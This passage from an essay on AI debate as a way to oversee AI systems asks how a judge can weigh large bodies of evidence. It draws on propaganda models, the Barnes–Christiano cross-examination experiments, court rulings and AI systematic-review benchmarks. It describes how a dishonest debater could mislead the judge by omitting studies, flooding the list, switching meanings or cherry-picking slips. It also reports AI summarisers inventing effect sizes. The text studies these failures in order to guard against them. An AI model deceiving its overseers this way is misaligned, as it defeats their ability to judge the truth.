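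A calculation for one of their settings shows why. Suppose 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. About 26% of these small studies will have more failures than successes, so the propagandist has about five to share each round. An average study adds 0.87 decibans in favour of the new treatment, but an average misleading one subtracts 2.6. A policy maker who listens to ten scientists gains 8.7 decibans per round and loses 13.8 to the propagandist. The policy maker would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to make progress towards the truth.

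Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of studies point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand do. A bigger difference between the treatments also makes misleading results rarer. But adding scientists can make matters worse if each policy maker still listens to the same number of them, because the propagandist then has more misleading studies to share.

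In another version, the propagandist runs honest experiments but hides the unwelcome results. This works best when the experiments are as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the 450 or so in which the treatment failed. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's studies is cheaper, harder to detect, and often more effective.

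The model doesn't prove that these tactics delayed action on smoking. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and tobacco companies gave money to politicians, so change might have been slow anyway. The policy makers in the model are also naive, because they treat the propagandist's studies as an ordinary sample. A sceptical reader of the kind Milgrom described would have given those studies much less weight.

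Unlike a debate, the model has no opponent whose job is to present the other studies. The closest it comes to a debate is a version with a "fair" journalist who reports one study from each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if they had seen two random studies, and never faster. In the setting above, one study from each side adds about 0.5 decibans on average, compared with 1.7 for two random ones. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give balanced coverage to controversial subjects, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air. Giving each debater equal space carries the same risk when the evidence favours one side.

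### Who decides what is on the list?

The sampling protocols for AI debate can't show what a debater left off the list. Suppose Alice defends a claim that 40 of the 100 studies support and 60 oppose. She lists all 40 supporting studies but only 20 of the opposing ones. She describes each accurately, so Bob won't find an error no matter how many he checks at random. Two-thirds of her list supports the claim, so her argument has a sensitivity of 4 and may well pass the test.

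Li and colleagues formally exclude this case. Under their aggregation rule, a set of subclaims is acceptable only if correct answers to them would give the right verdict on the main claim, and if people can easily verify this. A debater who proposes an unacceptable set loses at once. But to apply this rule to Alice's list, someone has to know that 40 studies are missing.

One remedy is to fix the inclusion rule in advance, for example by counting every trial of at least 200 patients in a certain database. The judge can then quickly check whether a disputed study belongs. The rule has to come from someone who doesn't know which side it will help. Suppose instead that a debater can choose among ten reasonable-sounding rules, each of which keeps 21 of the 100 studies, effectively at random. The chance that at least one produces a majority for the wrong side is about 79%.

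The aggregation rule needs the same protection. If the 40 supporting studies had 500 patients each and the 60 opposing ones had 100, the claim would lose 40 to 60 if the judge counted studies but win 20,000 to 6,000 if the judge counted patients. Counting patients would also remove the advantage of splitting one trial into five papers, provided nobody counts the same patients twice.

If both sides can extend the list, Alice gains nothing by omitting studies, because Bob can add the 40 missing ones himself. But both sides can also flood the list more easily. If Alice then adds 30 worthless studies that support her, the list has 70 studies for her and 60 against. Random checks can deal with this if the judge can recognise a worthless study, since three draws from her 70 would find at least one about 81% of the time. These checks wouldn't reveal that she had selected 30 sound but tiny studies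 from hundreds. A cut-off date before the debate would at least stop her from producing new studies for it.

Once the list of studies is settled, the judge can draw from it at random so that neither debater chooses the evidence. But random draws don't use what the debaters know about the studies. If one large trial matters more than all the rest, a draw of 11 will usually miss it. The judge could let each debater add a study or two of its own choosing, as long as the judge keeps those separate from the random sample.

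Debating an omission as a subclaim uses that knowledge better. Bob claims that Alice's list omits a specific study that meets the inclusion rule, and the judge needs to check only that study. Proving that a study is missing is much easier than proving that a list is complete. But if a single omission lost the debate, an honest debater who had found 97 of the 100 studies would lose too, so Bob should have to show that the missing studies would change the verdict. Here he would list all 40 and say that the full count is 60 to 40 against the claim. The judge can treat his list as sceptically as Alice's. His argument has a sensitivity of 6, so if it were false, 26 random checks would expose it with 99% probability.

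These remedies work best together. Someone other than the debaters should write the rules for including and aggregating evidence before anyone knows which side the rules favour. Both debaters could then add any evidence that meets the rules and challenge each other's omissions, and the judge would read a random sample of the evidence.

Even so, the list can contain only studies that at least one debater knows about. By the time the tobacco companies adopted their strategy, their own research had linked smoking to health risks. Historians learned much of what happened inside the companies from documents released through lawsuits in the 1990s, so an honest opponent in the 1950s could not have added that research to a list.

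## What does cross-examination add?

A debater who can't find missing evidence can still ask the other side about it and quote the answers to the judge. Such cross-examination can expose evasions, shared sources and omissions without taking much of the judge's time. It doesn't show the judge what conclusion the evidence as a whole supports. American courts have argued for decades over whether to weigh scientific studies together or test each one separately.

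### Questioning earlier copies of a debater

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 that introduced cross-examination to AI debate. In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem stood in for AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

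Debates without much structure didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Recursion, which narrows the debate to one disputed subclaim, made such questions harder to ignore, but it meant each argument had to fit into 250 characters, so the wording was often ambiguous.

In one debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the point under attack. The honest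 debater could try to explain the switch, but judges didn't reliably follow the explanation.

Barnes and colleagues' solution was to question a copy of the debater, saved just after it made the claim:

1. The honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice.
2. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling.
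3. If the copy says ice and air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases.
4. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes both.

The copy can't adjust its answer to the attack because it has no information about which attack is coming. Each question or answer is limited to 200 characters, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

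Human debaters can't be copied, so they needed a substitute. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave no accuracy figures to compare with their 90% target. They were also already encountering what were later called obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the error.

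### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long.

Suppose Alice misstates the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at each step is too large for the judge to read. In an ordinary debate, she would describe the memory at the halfway point, and Bob would pick the half that contains the error. But her description has to be vague, which lets her fill in the details later to suit whichever half he picks.

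With cross-examination, Bob can ask saved copies of Alice for single bits of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to the entire record without writing it down. Bob can then halve the range of steps containing the error *n* times, until he reaches one faulty step that involves only a few bits. If Alice gives a different value for one of those bits, he can quote the copy's earlier answer.

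The same method could commit a debater to the weight of every item in a body of evidence too large to list. With about a million findings, it would take twenty halvings to get from the total to a single finding. The method still doesn't help if Alice overstates every weight by an amount too small for the judge to notice.

The proof also assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows and can handle exponentially large objects, which isn't true of real debaters. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater benefits from giving answers that its own copies will repeat but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict. They worried that this could make training unstable.

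### Observations and repeated questions

Two features of the 2019 experiments limit what we can learn from them about accumulated evidence. First, Barnes and colleagues avoided questions whose answers rested only on observation. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, for instance, because videos clearly showed what the toy did but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They didn't expect debate to work for a debater who could offer only empirical evidence. Yet Wegener was roughly in that position when he argued for continental drift without a convincing mechanism.

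The team looked for puzzles that required several lines of reasoning, so the experiments tested accumulated arguments but not observations. Barnes later told the podcast host Daniel Filan that debate is at best a very inefficient way to extract some kinds of knowledge. For example, a model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data, and a judge could check that only by going through the data.

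The second feature is that a debater could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This works well against an evasive opponent. If the opponent's copies give each of two incompatible answers half the time, ten tries will produce both answers 99.8% of the time. But the rule also lets a debater cherry-pick an honest opponent's mistakes. If an honest debater's copies misspeak 1% of the time, ten questions about one claim produce a slip about 10% of the time, but ten questions about each of twenty findings produce at least one slip about 87% of the time.

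Barnes and colleagues told judges to rule against a debater on compelling evidence of a lie rather than weigh the overall strength of the two cases. This makes a true claim easier to defeat the more findings it rests on. Telling the judge how many copies of the debater gave each answer would take only a few characters and would help the judge recognize an isolated slip.

### A stack of papers in Dover

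The 2005 court case *Kitzmiller v. Dover* shows what questioning can do with a large body of evidence. Parents challenged a Pennsylvania school board that wanted biology pupils to hear about intelligent design, the view that some features of living things must have had a designer. The biochemist Michael Behe, who testified for the board, had written in a book that the scientific literature "has no answers" to the question of how the immune system originated.

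The trial transcript, *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* in the Talk.Origins Archive, shows how the parents' lawyer, Eric Rothschild, tested that statement. Behe had testified that he searched articles on the immune system for the words "random mutation". Rothschild got him to agree that transposition, in which a piece of DNA moves to a new place, is a kind of mutation. Behe also agreed that the word appeared in several of the articles' titles and that he hadn't searched for it. With a few questions, Rothschild had exposed an omission that the judge could understand without reading the articles.

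Rothschild then gave Behe a stack of articles and books on the evolution of the immune system. Behe had read some of the articles but none of the books. He said he would need an account of every mutation, the size of the population, and the advantage each mutation gave.

In his ruling, Judge John E. Jones III counted 58 peer-reviewed publications, nine books and several textbook chapters, and wrote that Behe had insisted they were not "good enough". This was slightly unfair, because the phrase was Rothschild's and Behe had rejected it, saying the articles were excellent but addressed a different question. But the judge had good reason to conclude that Behe was setting an unreasonable burden of proof for evolution. Jones also pointed out that arguments against evolution are not arguments for design.

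Behe was right that evidence for evolution is not always evidence for natural selection, as Darwin's own facts show. But when Rothschild attacked the claim of "no answers", Behe defended the much weaker claim of "no account of every mutation". The dishonest debater in the iceberg problem had switched meanings in the same way. Once Behe had stated his standard aloud, the judge could see that partial findings were unlikely to meet it, however many accumulated.

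The stack was weaker evidence than it looked. A judge can't tell from 58 titles how many independent lines of evidence there are, or how strongly each supports the conclusion. Behe also had a fair reason for not having read everything, since recent articles include earlier results. A lawyer could build a similar stack for a false claim. But Jones didn't have to rely on the number of publications, because the biologist Kenneth Miller had explained some of the main studies to him during the six-week trial.

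### Joiner's studies, one at a time

Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), American federal judges have had to check that expert scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. One question in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) was whether an expert can reliably draw a conclusion from several studies that are each too weak to support it.

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, often put his hands into transformer fluid, some of which contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer at 37 and sued the manufacturers. Because he had smoked for about eight years, he claimed only that PCBs had promoted the cancer. The trial judge excluded his experts' testimony and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Chief Justice William Rehnquist considered the studies one at a time:

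| Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|
| Infant mice developed tumours after injections of PCBs | The doses were massive and the cancer was of a different kind |
| An Italian factory that used PCBs had more lung cancer deaths than expected | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the factory |
| A Monsanto factory that made PCBs had somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected | The increase was not statistically significant |
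| Norwegian cable workers had significantly more lung cancer deaths | They had worked with mineral oil, and the study didn't mention PCBs |
| A group in Japan exposed to PCBs had significantly more lung cancer deaths | They had also consumed toxic rice oil and been in contact with other possible carcinogens |

Rehnquist concluded that the trial judge could reasonably find the studies insufficient "whether individually or in combination". He explained what was wrong with each study but hardly discussed the combination.

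Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on this point. Joiner's experts had relied on work by at least thirteen researchers, but the trial judge had discussed only six of the studies, and only one was in the court record. Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but thought an expert could reasonably infer from the Italian and Monsanto studies, together with others, that PCBs promote lung cancer. He also stressed that the Court had not said that admitting the testimony would have been wrong.

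### Milward's five lines of evidence

In 2011 a federal appeals court in Boston, the First Circuit, took an approach closer to Stevens's. Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, had worked with products containing benzene for about thirty years before he developed acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL). This disease is so rare, with fewer than four new cases per million people a year, that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers. Milward's expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, combined five lines of evidence instead:

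- Benzene causes acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), the broader group of diseases that includes APL.
- All types of AML probably begin in the same kind of stem cell.
- Substances that the body makes from benzene damage chromosomes in those cells.
- These substances also block a certain enzyme, and some cancer drugs that block the enzyme cause APL.
- A few studies had found more APL than expected among exposed workers.

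The First Circuit's correction to *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group* added that the last of these results was not statistically significant.

The trial judge had excluded Smith's testimony. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group*, Chief Judge Lynch (2011) reversed that decision because the trial judge had treated the evidence "atomistically", as if each part had to support Smith's conclusion independently. Lynch wrote that a jury should decide how strong the case was after hearing cross-examination and contrary evidence.

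Cross-examination had already narrowed the dispute. One of the companies' experts agreed that reasonable scientists think all types of AML arise from the same kind of stem cell. Another agreed that innumerable studies had shown that benzene damages the DNA of these cells. A judge can rely on such admissions without reading the studies, because the side that made them had strong reasons not to.

Milward eventually lost his case. According to *Reference Manual’s Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility*, a post on the defence lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, the trial court later excluded the experts who were to show that benzene had caused his own illness. The First Circuit upheld that decision in 2016 because, according to Mondaq's *The First Circuit Weighs Competing Studies About Relative Risk*, an expert had failed to analyse conflicting studies. An expert who asks a court to consider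 the evidence as a whole has to include the evidence against their conclusion.

Schachtman Law also complains that Smith and another of Milward's experts had founded an organisation that submitted a brief supporting the 2011 appeal without disclosing the connection. If so, support that looked independent came partly from the same people. A debater could have exposed the link just by asking who founded the organisation.

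### Should judges weigh the studies together?

In *Proving Causation* (2008), the philosopher Susan Haack gives the fullest defence of weighing evidence together. She compares evidence to a crossword, where we trust an entry more if it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, if those entries are secure, and if we have completed more of the puzzle. For example, evidence that workers exposed to a chemical often get a disease fits with evidence of how the chemical could cause it. Her companion article, *Warrant, Causation, and the Atomism of Evidence Law* (2008), argues that screening each item separately can keep a court from reaching the conclusion the evidence best supports.

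General Electric had accused Joiner's experts of believing that enough weak evidence becomes strong. Haack replied that additional evidence doesn't repair a flawed study but can give us reason to trust its conclusion. If you are interrupted while adding up a column of figures, you should be more confident in your total when someone else gets the same one. She accepts that the pieces of evidence have to fit together, and counts the massive doses given to the mice as a weakness in Joiner's case.

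Both sides have a point, because weak evidence adds up as long as it isn't worthless. Haack would not use likelihood ratios to settle this. She doubts that we can always rank how well evidence supports different conclusions, let alone measure it, and she says that experts rely on background knowledge they may not be able to state fully.

Her opponents object to this reliance on judgment. Schachtman Law's *Haack's Holism vs. Too Much of Nothing* (2012) mockingly calls the combined evidence the "whole gemish", and National Law Review's *Rejecting Milward* (2012) says that weighing it all together is no methodology. One of Joiner's experts testified that he had to put the studies together "in my mind". A lawyer can question such an expert about every study, but if the expert weighs them in his head, there is no written calculation in which the lawyer can point out an error.

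Haack recounts a case that supports the critics' caution. Mary Oxendine had a shortened forearm and only three fingers on one hand, and her parents blamed Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. Their expert combined chemical, animal, cell and human evidence, and admitted that none of it was sufficient alone. He found a 30% higher risk in one of the manufacturer's own studies by excluding the Canadian participants, who could have bought the drug without a prescription. A jury awarded the family $750,000 in 1983. The trial judge set the award aside, but an appeals court restored it, comparing the studies to pieces of a mosaic.

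By 1996 the manufacturer could present fourteen newer studies and two analyses that pooled earlier data, and the trial court ruled in its favour. The family's lawyer argued that the new studies were flawed. Haack takes no position on whether the drug causes birth defects. But an expert who decides how to adjust each study and then how to combine them has many chances to favour one side, even without meaning to.

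The law has since moved towards stricter screening. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by Daniel Capra, who advised the committee that drafted the change, explains that many courts had wrongly let juries decide whether an expert had enough data. The party presenting an expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not has a sufficient basis and reflects sound methods. IADC, an association of defence lawyers, published an argument that the amendment overrules the reasoning in *Milward*. Some courts may still follow the old approach, though. Faegre Drinker's *Old Habits Die Hard* criticises the First Circuit for quoting the new rule in 2024 and then following older cases.

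The amendment gives judges more responsibility for deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, but its wording does not require each study to be sufficient by itself.

### When is it fair to attack one item at a time?

An objection to a single item of evidence is fair if it shows that the item has little or no weight. The Norwegian study didn't mention PCBs, so it was hardly evidence about them, and better studies wouldn't change that.

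Other objections show only that an item can't prove the case by itself. The increase at the Monsanto factory was not statistically significant, but it is still some evidence. Suppose four equally large studies each find an increase of 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant because chance alone would match or exceed it, in either direction, about 23% of the time. If the studies are independent, measure the same effect and are the only such studies, their combined increase is 2.4 standard errors, which chance would match or exceed only about 1.6% of the time. A judge who discards each study for not being significant would miss this combined result.

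Sometimes an objection to one item should count against several. Smith's first line of evidence is that benzene causes AML, and the second is that all types of AML begin in the same kind of cell. The first bears on APL mainly because of the second. If APL begins in a different kind of cell, both lose most of their force, though the studies of exposed workers would still count. An opponent who finds a link like this, or finds that several papers rely on the same dataset, is right to concentrate on it.

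Cross-examination can make debaters apply the same standard to both sides. Before anyone reveals a study's result, a debater could ask one copy of its opponent how much the study should count if it supports the opponent, and ask another copy how much it should count if it doesn't. Suppose the copies give likelihood ratios of 3 and 1.1 for the same design and an equally strong result. The debater can then quote both answers in two lines to show the judge that the opponent weighs studies by their results.

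Even honest answers can mislead a judge who doesn't know how to combine them. If Bob asks Alice about each of her twenty weak findings, she has to admit every time that the finding alone doesn't prove her claim, but these admissions don't weaken the combined evidence.

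## Can a summary stand in for the evidence?

A judge who can't combine dozens of findings can read a summary by someone who has. Doctors and governments routinely rely on such summaries. A summary can stand in for the evidence if the judge can trace any part of it back to the studies, and if someone with opposing interests has looked for what it leaves out. AI systems are already good at finding and sorting studies, but they often draw the wrong conclusion from them.

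### From a question to a certainty grade

A systematic review summarises all the studies that meet a rule the reviewers set in advance. Many of the best-known reviews come from Cochrane, an international network of health researchers. In Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, use the example of whether compression stockings prevent blood clots on flights of more than six hours. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) divides a review into ten steps, of which these matter most here:

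1. The reviewers publish a protocol with the question, the outcomes and the methods. Cochrane treats it as a public record, which makes it harder to change the rules once the results are in.
2. They search databases with stated search terms, so that others can repeat the search.
3. They apply the inclusion rule to everything the search finds. Nine studies of stockings qualified.
4. They rate each study's risk of bias, for example by asking whether chance decided who got stockings and how many participants dropped out.
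5. They pool the results into one estimate.
6. They grade how certain the evidence is for each outcome.

In the simplest method of pooling, each study counts in inverse proportion to the square of its standard error (SE), the typical size of its chance error:

pooled estimate = Σ(estimateᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

A study with half the standard error of another therefore counts four times as much. For clots without symptoms, the pooled risk ratio was 0.10, so travellers with stockings had a tenth of the usual risk. If 10 in 1,000 low-risk travellers would otherwise get such a clot, 1 in 1,000 would get one with stockings. The results go into a summary-of-findings table, which has room for at most seven outcomes. Part of it looks like this:

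| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep vein clot without symptoms | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 (range 0 to 3) | High |
| Clot in a surface vein | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 (range 2 to 15) | Moderate |
| Swelling, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower | Low |
| Clot in the lungs | No cases among 2,821 travellers | No cases among 2,821 travellers | Not rated |

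The grades follow a system called GRADE, which more than 100 organisations use. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Raters lower the grade for five reasons: biased studies, unexplained differences between results, evidence that bears only indirectly on the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that some results went unpublished. They usually lower the grade by one level for each problem, or by two if the problem is very serious. They lowered the evidence on surface veins by one level because the range includes a small increase in risk. They lowered the evidence on swelling by two because nobody had validated the scale and the people using it knew who wore stockings.

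Raters can also raise a grade, mainly for non-randomised studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. GRADE has no standard step that gives credit when different kinds of evidence, such as trials, animal experiments and cell studies, agree. GRADE summarises individual lines of evidence well, but someone still has to combine them.

### How far do raters agree?

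In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had 25 people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of two raters rose from about 0.3 to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the group that developed GRADE. With four raters, reliability was about 0.8. Discussing the ratings to reach a consensus did not improve reliability.

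Those raters had just completed two training exercises. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) applied GRADE to three of their own reviews, which covered 189 studies, and agreed much less. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for the overall grade in one review and 0.18 in another. They couldn't calculate kappa for the third review, but the raters gave the same grade 58% of the time.

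Raters agreed least about precision, with kappas around 0.2. To judge whether an estimate is precise enough, a rater has to know how large a benefit would matter to patients, and often nobody had decided that. The raters also disagreed about whether "very low" meant poor evidence or no evidence. However, *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which reviews several such studies, reports that imprecision is among the more consistent ratings and indirectness is the hardest, so the difficulty of each rating seems to depend on the topic and the raters.

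A debate judge can check in a minute that nine studies contributed to a row of the table. But if the debaters disagree about whether the evidence should be graded as moderate or low certainty, a check by one expert settles little, because another expert might well have chosen the other grade.

### A committee that both sides could veto

Tobacco companies had long publicised selected studies on smoking. In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, wanted a summary of the evidence that they couldn't dismiss as partisan. His office listed about 150 scientists and doctors, and let medical societies, health charities, government agencies and the industry's own Tobacco Institute strike out any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. He then picked a committee of ten, about half of them smokers, from the remaining names.

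*Smoking and Health* (1964) drew on some 7,000 publications, combining animal experiments, clinical and autopsy studies, and population surveys. In seven large studies that followed men over several years, cigarette smokers died of lung cancer almost eleven times as often as non-smokers. The report examined whether the association was consistent, strong and specific, whether smoking preceded the disease, and whether the link fit what else was known about the disease. It concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. For women, it said only that the evidence, though less extensive, pointed the same way.

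The industry kept disputing the conclusion, but it couldn't easily say that its opponents had picked the committee. The veto covered only the choice of people, so neither side could use it to edit the text or choose the studies. However, it excluded many of the scientists who knew the subject best, since most of them had already stated their views. Two AI debaters could use the same kind of veto to choose a third model to write their summary. That would protect against a biased choice but not against mistakes that all the candidates share.

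### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted the opposing sides to take part directly. He proposed an institution for scientific judgment in 1967, and a presidential task force he led worked out the details of a "science court" in 1976. Each side would list the statements of fact its case depended on. The other side would accept or challenge each one, and a mediator would try to reword the challenged statements until both could accept them. The sides would then argue over the rest, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its findings on the facts but make no policy recommendations.

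Critics, including the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. For example, a court that rules only on whether a power station emits radiation above some limit has already accepted the limit. Others worried that an official verdict would give unsettled science too much authority, or that advocates would exaggerate their disagreements. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota suggested a science court on the health effects of a high-voltage power line. Farmers who opposed the line also wanted a hearing on whether the state needed it, and the court never met.

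The objection about values matters less in an AI debate about a factual question chosen in advance. It still applies to the list of statements, because a side can win by persuading the court to examine the facts that suit it, without disputing any of the others.

### What AI reviewers get right and wrong

AI systems already do some of a reviewer's work better than people. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, which, according to UBC Wiki, used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. When screening studies, it kept 96.7% of the eligible ones, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%, and it was about as good as they were at rejecting ineligible ones. It copied data from the studies with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. When it repeated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers found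 64. After people checked its output, the new data made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one.

Other results are less consistent. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI tools usually keep 88% to 96% of eligible studies but correctly reject only 44% to 81% of ineligible ones, and that they sometimes omit outcomes or invent numbers when extracting data. Their results also depend on which articles they can open. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools to find the 102 known articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The best tool found 42, or 82 when it could use a university library's subscriptions. A paywall can therefore bias a summary even when nobody has chosen the evidence to favor a side.

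Given all 102 articles, three tools identified the 18 that discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, but they also included 40% to 79% of the articles that mentioned it only in passing. Two experts judged the tools' summaries largely accurate but found little insight in them.

Models can also leave out evidence they have been given. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 86 published reviews. The best search tool placed 91.7% of the right articles among its first 200 results, but no system's final reports listed more than 51.2% of them. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the right articles, it listed 48% of them. The systems correctly classified the overall conclusion as positive, negative or mixed in only 51% to 62% of cases. They worked largely from abstracts, and some decisions needed the full text, so the test probably understates what they could do with complete papers.

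The conclusions are the weakest part of AI summaries. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems the questions behind 268 recent Cochrane reviews while blocking access to the reviews. They split each answer into single facts and gave it a score from 0 to 1 that combined accuracy and coverage. The best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The Cochrane reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 by the same method. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the answers contradicted the review at least once.

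Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 answers and found errors of synthesis in 18, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or making up the size of an effect, but errors in finding or choosing sources in only six. The scoring is somewhat harsh because it counts true statements against the system if the review didn't support them. Two doctors classifying such statements agreed only 69% of the time. OpenEvidence, a tool that many American doctors use, could look up the reviews containing the right answers but still contradicted them in about half of its answers.

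Summaries often drop the words that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for changes such as turning "patients in the trial improved" into "the drug helps patients", or adding a recommendation. The worst models broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking the models for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. The models date from early 2025 or before, and a change of tense may be harmless. But in a debate, whether a finding is evidence for the claim can depend on the missing words.

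AI systems do better at grading the strength of evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), most of the models' ratings of evidence on microbes and cancer were within one level of the experts' consensus. However, the limitations listed tended to be the same from model to model, while the experts identified different, complementary ones.

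Cochrane is running its own trial of AI tools, and Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol as *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. The trial compares the tools with the usual pairs of human reviewers in about 15 review updates, according to Cochrane Caribbean's *Cochrane Launches Pioneering Study to Assess AI Tools in Evidence Synthesis*.

For a debate judge, a summary that is easy to check may be more useful than one that is slightly more accurate. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps every figure attached to its study, outcome and time point, so a judge can check any figure without reading the others. A language model interprets the text, and ordinary programs do the arithmetic. The system scored 77% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong results, almost ten points more than the next best system,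 though the test covered only seven complete reviews.

### Scoring a summary by its predictions

We can also test a summary by how well someone who has read it, and not the data, can predict the data. Christiano proposed this in 2020, and Barnes developed it the following year in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. They wanted people to have access to what a model has learned from more data than anyone could read. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

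1. An AI system proposes a text, *z*, about what a large dataset shows.
2. People judge how plausible *z* would be without the data.
3. People who have read *z* predict the outcome *y* of each case *x* in the dataset. As there are far too many cases, a model learns to imitate their predictions.
4. The AI system searches for the text with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

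5. People, or the model that imitates them, use the winning text to answer new questions.

Suppose 1,000 patients took a drug and 550 recovered. One text gives the recovery rate for such patients as 55%, and a rival text gives it as 50%. Each recovery is 1.1 times as probable under the first text as under the second, and each failure is 0.9 times as probable, so each patient shifts the score by less than half a deciban. Over all 1,000 patients, the first text gains 21.8 decibans, which multiplies its odds against the rival by about 150, and the judge reads only one sentence and a score.

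This suits accumulated evidence because the difference between two texts' scores is the difference in their prior plausibility plus the weights of all the data. Debaters don't report the weights, so they can't inflate them. Alice couldn't turn 200 small overstatements into odds of 22,000 to 1, as she did earlier, because her text would have to predict the findings better than a rival text, and a false description predicts them less well on average than a true one.

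The predictions also have to depend on the text. If we rewarded a model for good predictions and a sensible-sounding explanation, nothing would ensure that the predictions came from the explanation. In imitative generalisation, the predictions come from people who rely on the text, or from a model that imitates those people.

Barnes presented this as a research proposal, and several parts are still missing. A text containing everything a large model knows might fill a library, so people would need AI help to use it and would have to trust that help. Its plausibility is also hard to judge piece by piece, because two statements that are each reasonable may be absurd together. People might be able to tell whether a change makes the text more or less plausible, which is easier than scoring the whole text. A text could also score well by leading readers to the right predictions without explaining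 why they are right.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses further problems that Irving raised. One possible solution is to restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can read, but this requires a reliable way to identify the knowledge a model contains, which is an unsolved problem.

Overlap and selection are still problems. Five records of one patient count five times unless the text accounts for the overlap, and whoever chooses the dataset can leave out unwelcome cases.

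### Three ways to summarise for a debate

Suppose Alice argues that airlines should recommend stockings on long flights to prevent dangerous clots, and Bob argues that the evidence doesn't support this. The judge has time to read a short summary and make one check.

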